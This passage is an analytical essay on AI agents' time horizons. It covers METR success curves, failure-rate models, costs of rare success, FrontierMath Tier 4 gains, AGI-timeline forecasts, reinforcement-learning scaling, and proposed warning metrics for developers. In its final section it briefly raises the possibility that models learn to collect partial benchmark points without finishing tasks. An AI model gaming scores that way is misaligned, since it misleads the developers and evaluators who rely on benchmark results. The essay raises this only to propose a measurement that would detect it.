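All of these curves average over many tasks, but a developer has to train on particular ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 60 hours on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the rest. On 12-hour tasks, it succeeds 87% of the time on the first kind and 12.5% on the second, so its average is 50% and its measured horizon is 12 hours. On 160-hour tasks, it succeeds 16% of the time on the first kind and about one time in a trillion on the second. The average is about 8%, which would be high enough for training if it applied to every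 task, but here the agent could start learning at once from only the first kind and would learn nothing from the second.

The agent in this example has a constant failure rate on every task, yet its average success rate falls more slowly than the constant-failure model predicts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a logistic curve as flat as Opus 4.5's can come from tasks whose failure rates stay constant or even rise as the work goes on. So the flat curves don't show that agents become more reliable as they get deeper into a task. Ord had already noted the problem of averaging in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

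A model tends to solve a given task either nearly always or nearly never, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Erdős problems. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the outcomes of separate runs were independent given a task's length, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%.

Zhao uses such runs to test whether the failure rate is constant. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and longer tasks are not harder per minute, then the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. For the five leading models in METR's older data, two runs both succeeded more often than this predicts. Under Zhao's assumptions, either the risk of failure rises during a task or difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. The result is tentative, because it disappears in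 the newer data when only tasks with human timings are counted. If it holds, the pass rate on an individual task falls faster with length than a constant failure rate would imply.

*How to game the METR plot* gives an early example of a zero success rate hidden by a smooth curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but in none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. The sample of tasks was tiny.

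Pass rates can also rise quickly from zero. METR lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed at least some of the time, including three it had never solved. Opus 4.6, the next version, solved one of those three every time and another in 83% of attempts, but never solved the third. METR usually makes about eight attempts per task, so the true pass rate may have been modest in some cases where the measured rate was zero. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, but this doesn't rule out training on similar ones.

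### What the games suggest

The waits in the games ranged from about six months for most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 to six or seven years for human-level play on Pitfall, and the wait on NetHack continues. Whether the aids that ended the other waits are available for a new task is a better guide to how long the wait will be on that task than the average of these waits.

| Aid | Software | AI research and mathematics | Laboratory work |
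|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Yes, with saved copies of the machine | Yes, though long computations may have to run again | Rarely |
| Demonstrations | Repository histories and runs by other models | Only for questions somebody has answered | Records to imitate, but few partway starts |
| Milestones chosen by people | Tests and checkpoints | Scores for some problems, little for open questions | Measurements such as a reaction's yield |
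| Prior knowledge | Extensive | Extensive, except about the missing idea | Extensive, but only an experiment settles the result |

The novelty bonus, which got agents through most of Montezuma's Revenge, is harder to transfer to programming. Reaching a new room in the game usually means progress, but almost every broken program is also new, so a bonus for unfamiliar code would mostly reward mistakes.

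There is reason to expect shorter waits for software, because language models start with relevant prior knowledge. DQN had to learn what a ladder was for, while a language model has already been trained on the programming language and thousands of similar programs. Software agents also have more money behind them than any Atari project had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents ran up more than $600 a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the top figure at $23,000 a day by November.

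Attempts also cost far more than in the games, which could make waits longer. The translation of Bun cost $165,000 and, by Sumner's estimate, replaced a year's work by three engineers, which comes to about $4,600 per month of one engineer's work. At that price, one success at a month-long task would cost about $25,000 with a pass rate of 18%, $460,000 with 1%, and $47 million with one in 10,300. These figures are rough because the Bun agents had unusually precise feedback, but the estimated cost depends heavily on which curve is used to predict the pass rate.

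For laboratory work, the price matters less than the wait for each round of experiments, which running more of them at once doesn't shorten.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The fastest recent rise from rare success was in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when the set launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

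The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in the problems and cut the set to 43. A correct solution to a flawed problem can be marked wrong, so these errors may explain part of the early failure. Even so, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose more than 700-fold. By comparison, on the logistic curve fitted to Opus 4.5, fourteen months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days would multiply the odds on a fixed set of tasks by less than four.

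So models can go from failing nearly every attempt at a set of problems to solving them within about a year. But Tier 4 was a favourable case. Somebody already knew the answer to each problem, attempts needed no equipment and could be restarted freely, and developers could practise on similar problems. Progress is less complete when nobody yet knows the answer, as Astra's results on the Erdős problems showed.

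### Published forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment research. The date is a goal with no stated probability. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal in October 2025, he called it "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

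The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its forecasters give medians, the dates by which they think this milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In a later update, the group shortened its timelines slightly again.

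A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers comes closest to addressing long tasks. Exame (2026), in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, reports the paper's tentative extrapolation that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's original paper extended the long-run trend to a horizon of 167 working hours, about a month, in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the same doubling time gives March 2028. This date is earlier because horizons grew faster than the long-run trend between the two starting points.

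These dates agree more closely than the evidence warrants. The AI Futures Project's model takes METR's horizons as an input, so its forecasts partly repeat METR's trend. The model is also very sensitive to how much harder each further doubling of the horizon becomes. METR notes that changing this parameter, for which there is little data, can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

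The milestones also require different abilities. A company might refuse to give up its coding agents long before they could finish a month-long project alone, because its staff could still divide the work and supervise the agents. An automated researcher under human supervision could also work without the judgement that agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' tests.

Forecasters in this field have sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. One group predicted from data up to April 2026 that models' time horizons on problems solved without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028. By September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The estimate is imprecise because Astra was near the test's ceiling, but even its lower bound of eight minutes exceeds the seven minutes forecast for 2028.

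### Can more compute sustain the trend?

Every date above assumes that horizons keep doubling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord gave a reason to doubt that they will, based on two charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computing to answer questions (inference) raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. The training curve for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, had a similar slope.

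One possible mechanism is that attempts lengthen as training proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computing grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much computing allows only ten times as many updates.

Weak returns from reinforcement learning mattered little at first because it made up such a small share of training costs. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in spending on it between o1 and o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the next multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump after GPT-5. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending.

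Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on a few points read from charts that lack numbers on one axis. Better algorithms can also increase the gain from additional computing. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computing. And companies had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was cheap.

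Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models work for longer, which raises the cost of every use. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, for example, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025. That December, it took 5 million tokens and cost about a third as much. The yearly estimate may make small models look better than they are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

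Falling costs would also make rare success less of a problem. If an attempt becomes five to ten times cheaper within a year, a success that costs $460,000 at a pass rate of 1% would then cost $46,000 to $92,000 at the same pass rate.

Ord's slope comes from a test on which the model already scored well above zero, so it doesn't directly measure how compute helps with tasks that a model almost never completes. The constant-failure model gives a rough answer. A developer who can afford N attempts per success can train on tasks of length

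T = H × log₂ N

With a 12-hour horizon and 128 attempts, a model would succeed once, on average, at a task of 84 hours. Ten times as many attempts would add only 40 hours to that length, and each attempt would also take longer. Doubling the horizon would raise it to 168 hours. If this estimate is roughly right, developers will reach month-long tasks mainly by improving the model on work it can already do sometimes, rather than by running more attempts at work it can't.

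Results since October 2025 count against an early end to progress. Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice Opus 4.5's, and scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply. These results don't refute Ord, who allowed for another jump and expected inference to supply further gains. To test his view, outsiders would need to know how much of each improvement came from reinforcement learning, which companies seldom publish.

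### Measurements that would give early warning

Three figures would show whether rare success is starting to limit training, and developers could report them without revealing how they train their models.

The most direct indicator is the share of tasks with no success in k attempts, on a list fixed in advance. The choice of k matters because 8 failures in a row are still compatible with a pass rate as high as 31% at the usual 95% level, while 128 failures lower that limit to 2.3%, close to the rate Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted for training. If average scores rise from one model to the next but the same tasks stay at zero, the progress comes from tasks that already supplied a signal. If most zeros disappear within a version or two, as two of three did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the waits are likely to be short.

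The cost per success should include the cost of failed attempts. On the Erdős problems, for example, each success cost about $16,000 with failures included, although the successful attempts themselves averaged about $330. Calculating the cost per success separately for each task would show which tasks are becoming cheap enough to train on. For a task with no successes, the amount spent so far at least indicates how much effort has gone into finding one.

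Partial scores should be tracked alongside completions on benchmarks that report both, such as *OSWorld 2.0*. If later models raise the partial score and completions then rise too, partial credit is guiding models towards finishing the tasks. If partial scores climb towards 80% or 90% while completions do not rise, the last steps may be much harder than the others, or the models may be learning to collect points without finishing the tasks.

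A more demanding experiment would help decide which curve to use. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. A developer could take one month-long project, set separate goals for its first day, first week and first fortnight, and record how the pass rate falls. This would separate the effect of length from differences between tasks, which is not possible with METR's data.
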